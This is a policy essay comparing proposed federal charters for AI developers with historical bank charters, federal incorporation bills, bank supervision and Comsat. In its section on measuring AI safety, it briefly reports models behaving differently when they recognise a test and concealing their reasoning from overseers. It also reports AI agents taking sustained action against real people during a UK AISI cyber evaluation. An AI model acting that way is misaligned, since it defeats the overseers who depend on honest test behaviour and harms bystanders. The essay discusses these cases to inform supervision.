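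In his message, Jackson conceded that a national bank was convenient but objected to this one. He argued that renewal would be a gift to the existing shareholders, who would receive a valuable privilege without competing for it. Citizendium's *Second Bank of the United States* quotes the complaint that foreigners held more than a quarter of the stock and that a few hundred Americans, mostly rich, held the rest. Foreign shareholders still could not vote, so Jackson argued that every share sold abroad left control with fewer people at home. He also thought the bank was unconstitutional, although the Supreme Court had upheld it in *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819, and he feared the power of a few directors who did not answer to voters.

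The bank's conduct gave that last fear some support. It lent money to members of Congress and to newspaper editors. These loans don't prove bribery, since banks ordinarily lend to prominent people and this one also lent to some opponents. But the bank depended on Congress for its existence, and it was paying Daniel Webster, a leading senator who spoke for it in Congress, as its lawyer. Webster was also a director of its Boston branch. In December 1833, during the fight, he wrote to remind Biddle that his retainer had not been renewed.

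Jackson defeated Clay easily and acted against the Bank before its charter expired. The charter allowed the Treasury secretary to move federal deposits elsewhere. When Secretary William Duane refused, Jackson dismissed him and appointed Roger Taney, who from October 1833 placed new deposits in selected state banks that critics called "pet banks". The Senate censured Jackson in March 1834, and a later Senate expunged the censure.

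Biddle responded by cutting credit further than the fall in deposits required, and wrote privately that only evidence of suffering would move Congress. Businesses failed, and many merchants who had supported the bank turned against him. In April 1834 the House voted against renewal, and Biddle eased credit later that year. He had used the bank's power over credit against an elected government, as Jackson had warned a private bank could.

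The five directors appointed by the president could not prevent this. Biddle handled much of the important business through committees that excluded them, and in 1833 they could only report to Jackson on what they had seen of the bank's spending. The three reserved seats on Jayapal's boards could prove similarly weak unless the law also guarantees those directors places on the committees that make the decisions.

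The federal charter expired in March 1836. Biddle had obtained a state charter from Pennsylvania, and the bank operated under it until it failed in 1841.

### What economic historians conclude

Economic historians generally think well of the Second Bank under Biddle before the Bank War. Green, in *Economic perspective on the political history of the Second Bank*, likens it to a modern central bank because of its close ties to the Treasury and its leading place in the banking system. Historians disagree more about how its end affected the economy.

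Earlier historians blamed Jackson for the credit boom of the mid-1830s and the crash that followed. Starting in the late 1960s, "new" economic historians, who relied more on monetary statistics, attributed most of the boom to inflows of silver from abroad. In *Rethinking the Jacksonian Economy*, Knodell (2006) examined the balance sheets of state banks from 1830 to 1836 and found that removing the national bank did magnify the boom. State-chartered banks replaced its branches as lenders.

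The Panic of 1837 had other causes. In 1836 Congress ordered the Treasury to distribute its surplus among banks across the country, and Jackson's Specie Circular required buyers of large tracts of public land to pay in coin. Both measures drew coin inland. Economic Historian's *The Panic of 1837* reports that reserves at the New York banks holding federal deposits fell from $7.2 million in September 1836 to $1.5 million the following May. British lenders were calling in loans at the same time.

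The pet banks were less to blame than historians once thought. According to *Daniel Walker Howe discusses the economic panic of 1837 and its repercussions*, most were run responsibly under Treasury supervision, except some belonging to Taney's friends in Baltimore.

Rousseau (2021) concludes that the way Jackson's side dismantled the Second Bank led to financial failure and recession in the short term, but that in the long run banking services probably spread more widely and capital went to better uses. If so, the privileged national bank had been holding back some useful competition even while it did its public job well. Rousseau also finds that chartered banks in New York City helped to destroy the Second Bank, which means that competitors contributed to both refusals to renew a charter.

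### What a renewal vote does to a company and to Congress

When a charter has an expiry date, the government can end it by not renewing it, a sanction that ordinary companies never face. Congress does not have to prove wrongdoing in court, and the company has to make the case for a new law. The 1811 and 1832 fights show that elected officials will use this power even against a very large and useful company.

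The fights over the banks' charters also show the drawback of requiring renewal, which is that it gives companies an incentive to lobby. If renewal were worth $100 billion to an AI developer, and a campaign of lobbying and donations would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, spending up to $1 billion on the campaign would be worthwhile. Rivals would have a similar incentive to lobby against renewal, since they would gain the developer's customers if it lost.

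The president, as well as Congress, could use charter renewal to pressure a company. If Congress grants renewals by ordinary statute, the president can veto them, and 34 senators can then sustain the veto. A president could demand almost anything in return for a signature, including changes to a model's answers about politics. The president could make the demand privately, and a developer whose business depended on renewal would find it hard to refuse.

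A more basic difficulty is that neither renewal vote depended mainly on how well the bank was doing its job. If a developer expects safety to count for little in its own renewal vote, the vote gives it little reason to spend more on safety. Jayapal's quarterly certifications and federal testing would at least give Congress a record to consider, though members could ignore it, as the House ignored Gallatin's recommendation.

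Jackson's strongest objection was to the bank's power, a problem that an examiner checking its loans would have missed. Some of the worry about AI companies is also about their power, and elected representatives should decide how much power a private company has. That is a reason to keep Congress involved, but Congress can be involved without holding a vote on a fixed date to decide whether each company survives.

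The ten-year term would create problems that the banks did not have. If all the large developers received charters when the system began, all the charters would expire together. Congress could hardly reject several of them without disrupting everyone who relied on AI, and the companies could lobby as a bloc. Staggered expiration dates would make it easier to refuse a single developer, because its customers could move to the others.

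The other problem is finance. Broz argues that governments can gain by limiting their own power. Britain, for example, could borrow more cheaply once the Bank of England's position limited what the Crown could do to its lenders. A renewable charter has the opposite effect as it nears expiry. Investors asked to pay for a data centre in the charter's ninth year would want to know who would repay them if renewal were refused, and might demand a higher return or wait for the vote. The developer might also rush out profitable products while it still could.

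A carefully drafted statute could prevent some of these problems. Biddle chose to apply for renewal in an election year, which a statute could prevent by fixing when applications open. It could also require a developer to keep serving existing customers while its renewal was pending, so that it could not copy Biddle's contraction of credit. Moving to a state charter, as Biddle did in 1836, would not help an AI company, because Jayapal's federal charter would be compulsory.

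The Federal Reserve also started with a twenty-year charter, but Congress made it indefinite in 1927 (Wells 2023, *The Bank War*). Congress can still amend or repeal the law at any time, but if it does nothing, the Federal Reserve continues. In 1811, by contrast, a tied Senate was enough to close the First Bank. An indefinite charter would greatly reduce the pressure on AI companies to buy votes, but it would leave the public relying on a supervisor willing to act between elections.

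## Proposals for federal incorporation from the Progressive Era to the Accountable Capitalism Act

Congress chartered each national bank individually. Around 1900, reformers began to want a much broader law that would make every large company answer to the federal government for how it was organised. Members of Congress have introduced bills of this kind ever since, and none has become law.

### How states came to compete for companies

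Companies may incorporate in any state, and they pay fees and annual taxes to the one they choose. A state can therefore earn money from companies based elsewhere by offering corporate law they like.

New Jersey was the first to do this on a large scale. In 1890 its governor, Leon Abbett, needed to close a budget deficit, and James Dill, a Wall Street lawyer, wanted an easier way to organise his clients' businesses. *Progressive Era Conceptions of the Corporation* (Hutchison, 2017) describes how they changed the state's corporation law. An 1893 law clearly allowed New Jersey companies to buy the stock of companies in other states, so one holding company could control businesses across the country. In 1896 a commission under Dill rewrote the whole statute. About half of the industrial consolidations between 1895 and 1904 took New Jersey charters, and the state's revenue from corporate taxes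 rose from under $1 million in 1895 to nearly $3 million in 1905.

Delaware copied the New Jersey statute and charged less. Even New York and Massachusetts revised their laws to avoid losing companies. In 1913 New Jersey passed strict antitrust rules that its outgoing governor, Woodrow Wilson, had advocated, and companies moved to Delaware. A century later, more than half of publicly traded American companies were incorporated in Delaware.

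### Why some large companies wanted a federal charter

Populists such as William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic presidential candidate, thought that states like New Jersey had allowed monopolies to grow. In 1899 Bryan proposed requiring a federal licence for any corporation that did business across state lines. To keep the licence, a corporation would have to disclose details of its business, hold no monopoly and issue no "watered" stock, meaning stock sold for more than the company's assets were worth. Critics believed that companies raised prices to pay dividends on such stock.

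Many leaders of the largest companies also wanted a federal law, for nearly the opposite reason. Several testified to the Industrial Commission, which Congress created in 1898 to study the economy. John D. Rockefeller of Standard Oil recommended federal incorporation, and John Archbold, who by then ran the company, complained that state laws differed. Ohio's attorney general had sued Standard Oil and come close to dissolving it. A federal charter might protect a company from such suits, and some executives hoped that federal approval of mergers would also replace the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust law of 1890. Even Dill favoured a federal law, modelled on New Jersey's.

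The commission recommended compulsory financial disclosure, a federal tax on corporations and stronger antitrust law. It considered federal incorporation too radical for the time being.

### The bills of Roosevelt and Taft

In 1903 Congress created the Bureau of Corporations to investigate companies and report to President Theodore Roosevelt, who decided what to publish. The following year its head, James Garfield, proposed requiring companies in interstate commerce to hold a federal licence and meet federal standards for their finances and management.

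Congress did not act on this proposal, but the Bureau tried something like it informally. Between 1904 and 1906, several large companies, many of them controlled by the bank J.P. Morgan, opened their records to the Bureau. In return, the Bureau privately warned them about violations so they could change their practices and avoid prosecution. Hutchison suspects that a formal licence would have worked the same way, protecting companies that cooperated with the administration and giving it leverage over the rest. This seems to me a sound warning for AI, where a regulator would also depend heavily on developers' cooperation to learn what their models can do.

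The Hepburn bill of 1908 (not the Hepburn Act of 1906, which dealt with railroad rates) would have made the arrangement official. Roosevelt's officials drafted it with business leaders, including Morgan's lawyers, and with the union leader Samuel Gompers. Companies that chose to register with the Bureau and disclose their business and finances could submit mergers and other agreements for advance clearance. Unregistered companies would still risk prosecution under the Sherman Act. Unions that made their own disclosures would be entirely exempt from that act.

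Support for the bill collapsed within weeks, as smaller manufacturers objected to its protection for unions and opponents of the trusts objected to its clearances. Morgan's lawyers had hoped the bill would protect companies, but Roosevelt had added a good deal of presidential control. The Senate Judiciary Committee rejected the bill in January 1909, comparing the power to excuse companies from the Sherman Act with the power James II had claimed to exempt people from English law.

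President Taft proposed a voluntary federal charter in *Message Regarding Economic Legislation* (1910). Companies that took the charter would issue stock only for cash or fairly valued property, file regular reports and generally hold no stock in other companies. In exchange, the charter would protect them from undue interference by the states. Taft told Congress that the Sherman Act would still apply in full, but Hutchison describes the resulting bills as a shield against federal as well as state antitrust law.

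The bills failed because Democrats and progressive Republicans wanted the government to be able to revoke charters, and the bills' business supporters, who wanted charters mainly for legal certainty, would not agree. An AI charter would raise the same conflict. Jayapal's framework would also leave state laws in force, so it lacks what most attracted Rockefeller to federal charters.

### Why the early bills failed

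Defenders of the states were not the main obstacle to Taft's plan. The Spectator (1910) reported that critics were already attacking it as an invasion of state rights, but Hutchison finds no organised resistance even from New Jersey, which stood to lose the most. Richard Parker, a New Jersey congressman, sponsored the House bill.

Hutchison argues that some supporters of federal chartering wanted to replace permissive state laws, while others wanted to escape restrictive ones. Because these aims were incompatible, the two groups could agree on a federal charter only while its terms were unwritten. For example, in 1911 and 1912, business leaders asked the Senate for a licensing system under which officials could approve price-fixing agreements. Senator John Sharp Williams proposed strict limits on companies, with no official able to waive them. The committee considering the two proposals endorsed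 neither.

Smaller measures also reduced the pressure for federal incorporation. The corporation tax of 1909 required companies to report their finances to the government. In 1914 Congress created the Federal Trade Commission and strengthened antitrust law with the Clayton Act. The 1914 measures gave each side part of what it wanted but did not settle what purpose a company should serve.

### The revivals of the 1930s and 1970s

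The Depression revived interest in federal incorporation. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Center for Audit Quality Gallery on Corporate Governance*, the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 contained little on corporate governance partly because people expected a federal incorporation law to follow. Senator Joseph O'Mahoney introduced a licensing bill in 1935, and President Franklin Roosevelt and the American Federation of Labor endorsed the proposal.

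Senator William Borah's *Corporation Licensing Act of 1937* was narrower and dealt mainly with monopoly. Most corporations in interstate commerce would have needed a licence from the Federal Trade Commission. The commission would have refused licences to companies that were breaking antitrust law and would have had to revoke the licence of any company a federal court found guilty of breaking it.

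O'Mahoney and Borah then combined their efforts in a bill that covered much more. Comstock (1938), writing for the Merchants' Association of New York, gives a hostile but detailed account of it. The bill applied to companies with more than $100,000 in assets, and potentially to smaller competitors too. Licensed companies could not employ children under sixteen, discriminate against women in pay or obstruct unions. New companies would also have had to keep their main place of business and hold their board meetings in the state that incorporated them. That rule would have ended most of the competition among states without creating any federal corporations. Under such a rule, OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably have had to incorporate in California.

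The merchants objected that the commission could accuse a company, hear the case itself and deny the licence. Business groups had also come to oppose almost anything associated with the New Deal. Time noted that the New York Stock Exchange was on record in favour of federal charters, but that the proposal alarmed businesses, coming on top of so many other new controls. In 1938 Roosevelt gave up on the bill and recommended a committee of inquiry instead.

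Corporate scandals and disappointment with antitrust law revived interest in federal incorporation in the 1970s. *Federal Corporate Chartering*, a law review article from early in the decade, observed that industrial concentration had risen sharply during eighty years of antitrust enforcement. In 1976 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, with Mark Green and Joel Seligman, proposed federal incorporation for all major industrial, retail and transport companies. Each director would have been responsible for a particular concern, such as employee welfare, consumer protection or the environment. Congress held hearings in 1976 and 1977 but passed nothing. Hutchison thinks the plan was too ambitious and that, although it was supposed to protect shareholders, the duties it imposed to others would probably have cost shareholders money.

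### The Accountable Capitalism Act

Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the Accountable Capitalism Act in August 2018. The bill would have required any company organised under state law with more than $1 billion in annual gross receipts to get a charter from a new office in the Commerce Department, and given companies already above that threshold two years to do so (Warren, 2018). She reintroduced it on December 11, 2024, shortly before the congressional term ended, and it again failed to become law.

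The case for the bill rests largely on who owns stock. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) argues that maximising shareholder returns mostly enriches the wealthy, because the richest 10% of households own about 93% of American-held corporate shares.

The U.S. Senate's reintroduced *Accountable Capitalism Act* (2024) would have companies keep their state certificates and add a federal charter. Directors would have to seek a general public benefit and balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects. Employees would elect at least two-fifths of the board. Companies would need the approval of 75% of shareholders and 75% of directors to spend more than $10,000 for or against a political candidate. Executives and directors would have to hold new shares for at least five years before selling them, with some exceptions.

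A state attorney general could petition the office to revoke a company's charter. The office's director would consider whether the company had engaged in repeated, egregious and illegal misconduct that caused significant harm, and whether it had failed to address the causes. The commerce secretary would also have to approve the revocation, and courts could review it. The company would have 180 days to respond, the director would have another 180 days to rule, and revocation would take effect a year after the ruling. The process could therefore take almost two years. That might be acceptable for a bank that had repeatedly cheated its customers, but it would be far too slow for a dangerous AI model.

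The economist Jeffrey Miron, whom the American Booksellers Association quotes, objected that the bill would drive companies abroad and that employees would lose their jobs. The objection has some force, because the bill covers only companies organised under the law of a state or territory. The new office could write rules against deliberate avoidance, but companies would find it harder to escape a requirement like Jayapal's, which would apply to anyone doing business in the United States.

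### Whether competition among states makes corporate law worse

In 1974 William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, called Delaware "a pygmy among the 50 states" that set national policy to attract fees. He argued that managers have a large say in where a company incorporates, so states compete by favouring managers over shareholders. Cary wanted federal minimum standards to stop this race to the bottom.

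Ralph Winter of Yale replied in 1977 that Delaware's law gave shareholders roughly the economically efficient level of protection. If it let managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies, making it more expensive for those companies to raise money. Managers would then have a reason to incorporate in a state whose law investors trusted, so on Winter's view competition among states improves the law.

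Roberta Romano argued that Delaware stays ahead because it is a small state that gets much of its revenue from incorporation. It can credibly promise to keep its law attractive, since breaking the promise would damage its own budget. New Jersey's history fits this account. By 1913, corporate taxes had become a smaller part of its budget, so driving companies away would do less damage to its finances.

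Delaware's popularity cannot settle the dispute, because both sides predict it. Cary would expect managers to choose a state that favoured them, and Winter would expect companies to choose a state that investors trusted. Other scholars question how much states compete. They think Delaware has had an effective monopoly on incorporating out-of-state companies for decades, and that the threat of federal legislation is the main check on it. If so, even failed federal bills may have influenced state law.

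This debate is mainly about shareholders, which limits its usefulness for AI. If Winter and Romano are right, share prices would push states to protect investors, but not necessarily people who own no shares and might be harmed by a model. New Jersey's experience in 1913 is more relevant, since companies left when the state tightened its law to protect the public. That supports setting safety duties nationally, even if Delaware serves investors very well. If Cary is right, the remedy might be stronger shareholder rights, which could make an AI developer more commercial and no safer.

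### What a general charter could reach in an AI company

OpenAI and Anthropic would both need charters under Warren's bill, but a developer that trained a dangerous model before earning much revenue would not. The duties the bill gives directors would change little at either company, since both are already public benefit corporations. Only the company or its large shareholders, generally those with at least 2% of a class of shares, could sue to enforce these federal duties, and they could not collect damages from the company for its failure to produce a public benefit.

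The employee directors would matter more. On a board of ten, Anthropic's employees would elect at least four, so the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to choose all six others to keep its majority. At OpenAI, the Foundation would lose its power to appoint the whole board. Employees often know about safety problems before anyone else, and the directors they elected could bring those problems to the board. But many employees also own shares, so they might be as reluctant as other investors to delay a profitable release.

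The Accountable Capitalism Act does not cover product testing. Its threshold would include supermarkets and oil companies as well as AI developers, and a rule that suited all of them could hardly specify how to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. A charter could require a board to consider the public before releasing a model. But under the bill, disinterested directors would have done their duty if they informed themselves and rationally believed that the release was in the company's best interests, even if they were wrong.

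A general charter could give officials more access to information. Borah's 1937 bill would have let the Federal Trade Commission require special reports from licensed companies and examine them periodically, at the companies' expense. Congress could write similar powers into a modern charter and extend them to safety records. Officials could then read a developer's test results, but they would need a separate law to require particular tests or block a release.

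## National bank charters and continuous supervision

A national bank's charter subjects it to prudential supervision, in which officials examine the bank's soundness for as long as it operates and can order changes before it fails. Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal wants similar round-the-clock federal oversight of AI companies. Banks provide the best evidence on whether such supervision works, because economists have compared banks that received more or tougher supervision with banks that received less.

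### From application to receivership

Nobody may open a national bank without approval from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The OCC (2016) requires a business plan, a director's oath, and a notice published in a local newspaper. According to the OCC's *Becoming a National Bank*, applicants file the same application with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

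The OCC then checks whether the applicant meets its standards, which for financial technology companies include skilled managers, adequate capital and a clear path to profitability, according to the National Law Review. Organisers must also describe every product and service "with particularity", according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Clarifies Standards for Bank Licensing Filings*, and the OCC may approve the plan, approve it with conditions or reject it. Once open, the bank must keep to banking and closely related activities.

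A national bank must also keep enough capital, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with $100 billion in assets and $8 billion in capital can survive a loss of up to 8% of the value of its assets. Regulators refine this ratio of capital to assets by giving risky loans more weight than government bonds. Since 1991, federal law has required a bank that falls below set capital ratios to restrict its dividends and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its capital drops to 2% of its assets, it normally goes into receivership within 90 days.

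The largest national banks have OCC examiners working in their offices all year. Smaller banks get a full examination every 12 or 18 months. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that in September 2026 federal banking agencies raised the size limit for the 18-month cycle from $3 billion in assets to $6 billion. Examiners score each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. These CAMELS ratings are confidential, partly because news of a bad one could start a run.

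When examiners find a problem, they usually begin by telling the bank in writing to fix it. The next step is an informal agreement, followed by public orders, fines and the removal of executives. If the bank fails, the OCC appoints the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC takes control from the shareholders, sells the bank or its assets and pays insured depositors, often over a weekend.

### Evidence that supervision makes banks safer

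Supervisors spend extra time at banks that are already in trouble, so simply comparing banks that get more supervision with banks that get less would make supervision look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using the twelve districts through which the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies. Supervisors spend more hours on the largest banks in each district, even after the economists account for size, complexity and risk. A bank can therefore get more attention than a very similar bank in another district because the other banks in its own district are smaller.

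Hirtle and colleagues matched such banks and found that those receiving more supervisory attention held safer loans, were less volatile and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. In a 2016 draft, the researchers also found that these banks set aside reserves for losses more cautiously. In a summary of the work, they reported that the banks' shares were less risky but also returned less to shareholders.

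This is good evidence, although the economists worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks, and a bank's prominence in its district might affect it in ways unrelated to supervision. The evidence also concerns ordinary fluctuations in banks' results. Loan losses happen every year, so economists can measure whether supervision reduces them, but the AI accidents that most worry people have few or no precedents.

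In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) studied how much the choice of examiner matters. State-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a schedule fixed by law, so both apply the same rules to the same bank. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at banks with less than $10 billion in assets. It excluded national banks, which have only one examining agency.

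The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly offset this by raising ratings more often. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and a bank whose state examiners were relatively lenient was more likely to get into severe trouble later.

In the 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues attributed part of the difference to regulatory capture. In a 2013 version, they found no support for corruption, including the hope of a job at a bank, and pointed to state officials' concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and funding. An AI supervisor could also be lenient without any corruption if its officials cared a great deal about American leadership in AI or if it could not afford good engineers. Alternating two teams of examiners at each developer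 would at least show which team was more lenient.

### Banks that chose their regulator

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could choose their federal supervisor by changing charters. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter and moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being more accommodating. Both agencies were funded by fees from the institutions they supervised, so each had a financial reason to attract and keep large ones.

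The Office of Thrift Supervision also supervised IndyMac and Washington Mutual, which both failed in 2008. Leniency was probably not the only reason they failed, since the law required savings institutions to concentrate on mortgages, where the crisis began. Congress nevertheless abolished the agency in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and restricted charter changes by banks under serious enforcement orders.

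Jayapal's compulsory charter would remove most of this choice. An optional AI charter would bring it back, especially if the chartering agency depended on fees from a handful of developers. Losing one developer could cost the agency a large part of its budget.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 after its supervisors had spent well over a year documenting its weaknesses. It was a state bank, so the Federal Reserve and California's bank regulator examined it, using much the same methods as the OCC. Its customers were mainly technology companies backed by venture capital, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured. When it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and sought new capital, depositors rushed to withdraw their money within two days.

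The bank had grown extremely fast. According to the Federal Reserve, hours of supervision fell between 2017 and 2019 while the bank was growing, and examiners gave its liquidity the top rating every year from 2017 to 2021. Supervisors assigned a larger and more experienced team only after the bank had passed $100 billion in assets. In November 2021 that team reported six weaknesses in how the bank managed liquidity. The team considered downgrading the bank, but it and Federal Reserve Board staff decided that more evidence was needed because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier.

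After the downgrade in August 2022, supervisors began drafting an informal agreement with the bank, which was still a draft when the bank collapsed seven months later. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* acknowledges that they had stronger options, such as limiting the bank's risks while it fixed its controls. The bank also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. Supervisors could have cited this as a violation but chose to wait because the bank was looking for someone to fill the post.

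When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open safety warnings, triple the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve (2023). Only six dealt with liquidity and one with interest-rate risk, while about a dozen concerned information technology. This partly supports a witness who told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had been assertive enough, but about processes rather than the financial risks that made the bank fail. An AI supervisor could easily make the same mistake, because it is much easier to check that a developer has written a safety policy than to find out what its model will do.

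The capital ratio also failed to reflect SVB's losses. Examiners rated the bank's capital satisfactory throughout, yet at the end of 2022 it had about $16 billion in equity and about $15 billion in losses on bonds that accounting rules let it record at cost. The bonds had little default risk, so they also had little weight in the risk-adjusted ratio.

Officials still disagree about why supervisors were slow. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review partly blamed how the Board had carried out a 2018 law relaxing rules for mid-sized banks, and a less assertive style of supervision. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. The Board had also raised the threshold for its stricter programme from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed SVB's entry into it by at least three years.

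Bowman (2026), in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, announced the results of another review, by the consulting firm Starling. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that Starling blamed a culture in which examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. Starling concluded that the 2018 law had not caused the delays. Senator Warren called the report an attempt to rewrite history and justify deregulation. The Federal Reserve has not released the full text, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first results as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. These results are therefore weak grounds for overturning what staff said in 2023. Both explanations could also be true, since examiners who expect their superiors to demand more proof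 have a good reason to do nothing.

In its second set of results, Starling blamed divided authority between the Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks. The Federal Reserve now requires examination teams to report monthly on problems they were unsure whether to act on. It has also cut its supervision division by about 30%. Fewer layers of approval might speed up decisions, but SVB's supervisory team was also understaffed, with 15 of its intended 20 people at the end of 2022.

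### Political pressure through supervision

A supervisor with broad discretion can also press a bank to do things that have little to do with its soundness. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for businesses it considered prone to fraud. Payday lenders accused the FDIC of using the campaign to make banks drop lawful customers. Cryptocurrency companies made a similar accusation a decade later. Letters that the FDIC eventually released show that it had asked some banks to pause or hold back from cryptocurrency business.

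Regulators defended such requests as caution about fraud and volatile deposits, which are legitimate concerns. Banks also close accounts on their own initiative to avoid trouble under money-laundering law. But an examiner's request is confidential, and a bank that depends on the examiner's goodwill will seldom challenge it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce regulated companies into punishing a group for its views, but a group can use that ruling only if it learns about the pressure.

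Much of the argument concerned "reputation risk", the idea that a customer's bad name might harm the bank. In 2025 the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve removed it from their examinations. That August, President Trump signed an order directing regulators to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics or religion. The government was now using supervision to make banks keep customers. In October the OCC and the FDIC proposed limiting formal criticism of banks largely to practices likely to cause material financial harm.

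A narrow definition of harm makes supervision harder to abuse, but it can also delay action on weaknesses that have not yet caused harm. Balancing these risks would be harder for AI, because officials could use a word as vague as "unsafe" to apply the same private political pressure that a charter renewal would allow. A statute could list the dangers that count, such as help with biological weapons, and require supervisors to publish any request that a developer drop a customer or change the opinions its model expresses.

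### How each element would apply to an AI developer

| Bank supervision | Possible counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Application and business plan | Plan for training, security and release | The developer may not know what a model can do until it has trained it |
| Limits on activities | Separation from cloud, search and other businesses | Separation may not make models safer |
| Resident examiners | Officials with access to staff, test results and unreleased models | Few qualified people, and high private salaries |
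| Confidential ratings | Ratings of security, testing and control of models | The public could not check them |
| Capital ratio | None yet | No agreed measure of safety |
| Escalating orders | Orders to fix safeguards, restrict internal use or stop training | Officials may wait for proof |
| Receivership | Official control of the company and its models | Copies and harm may already have spread |

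Resident examiners are the part of bank supervision most worth copying, because they could monitor a model while the developer was still using it only internally. They could read incident reports, speak to worried employees and compare the company's public statements with its own test results. Supervisors also examine several large banks at once, asking each the same questions. Doing this with AI developers would show whose safeguards were lagging, which is hard to learn from documents that each company writes in its own way.

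Like bank examiners, examiners of AI developers could also act early. An examiner who found weak security could order a developer to keep its most capable model off the internet until it fixed the problem. The developer would lose some time, but the examiner would not have to wait until someone was harmed.

Keeping supervisory ratings secret is harder to justify for AI companies than for banks. An AI company's customers have no deposits to withdraw, so publishing a poor rating would not make the company fail in two days. Supervisors could publish ratings and withhold only details that would help attackers.

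### The problem of measuring AI safety

Supervisors have no measure that shows whether one frontier model is twice as safe as another, or whether a developer has fallen below a required minimum. They can test whether a model helps with a particular dangerous task, but if they find no danger, the reason may be only that they asked badly or that the model recognised the test and behaved differently. Bank examiners do not face this second problem when they review a loan book.

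A model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, is one promising source of evidence. An overseer who reads it can sometimes spot a plan to break a rule. But the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, still called for standard ways to measure how clear and faithful this text is.

The evidence a supervisor would rely on is also getting worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, tracks how easily an overseer could catch a model doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that models increasingly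 solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. A supervisor could therefore give a developer the same score two years in a row even though the second score was much less reliable.

Making such a score a condition of the charter could make the score even less reliable, because a developer might train its models to write reasoning that looks reassuring, which the Frontier Model Forum advises against. Banks game their capital ratios too, but even capital held only to satisfy regulators absorbs losses, while a good test result provides no such buffer. An AI developer could, and probably should, hold financial reserves to compensate victims, but these would not stop a dangerous model from acting.

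Without an agreed measure, Congress could not easily copy the rule that forces regulators to close a bank at 2%. It could write narrower triggers, such as a requirement to keep a model under specified security if it gives substantial help with a biological weapon in an official test. Examiners would have to judge everything else, and SVB's examiners took nine months to turn serious findings into a lower rating. Jayapal's rule that developers must demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems could shorten such delays, because uncertainty would delay the system's release rather than the supervisor's action.

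Examining an AI system can be dangerous, whereas a bank examiner does not make a bad loan worse by reading it. During a UK AISI cyber test in 2026, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and tightened its controls before resuming most of its testing.

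### Closing a bank and recalling a model

Receivership works for banks because most of the damage from a bank failure is financial. The FDIC can transfer deposits to another bank, and the government can cover customers' losses, as it did for Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors. Taxpayers or other banks may bear the cost.

Receivership would be useful for AI. A developer that ran out of money might dismiss its security staff or sell its models to the highest bidder. A receiver could guard the models, keep essential services running and find a safe buyer. The OCC already expects financial technology companies seeking a charter to plan for financial failure, and an AI charter could require each developer to name in advance who would control its models if the company failed.

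A receiver could also switch off a model that ran only on the company's computers. Like Jayapal's emergency shutdown, the receiver could not reach copies that other people already held, including stolen ones, or undo an attack that a model had helped to carry out. Even a successful recall may only briefly delay access to similar abilities. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released only four to seven months earlier. It is sometimes tolerable for bank supervisors to discover their mistake when the bank fails, but supervisors of the most dangerous models would have to act before release, and in some cases before the developer used the model internally.

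## Comsat, a private company with a public mission and presidential directors

In 1962 Congress authorised the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a company with private shareholders that would help build a worldwide satellite system. Congress let the president appoint three of Comsat's fifteen directors to try to steer the company from within, as well as supervising it from outside as bank examiners do.

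### Why Congress wanted a satellite company

The Soviet Union put the first person into space in April 1961, and two days later President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The United States trailed in crewed flight but led in communications satellites, so it could expect a quicker victory there. The satellites would also bring American television and telephone links to developing countries.

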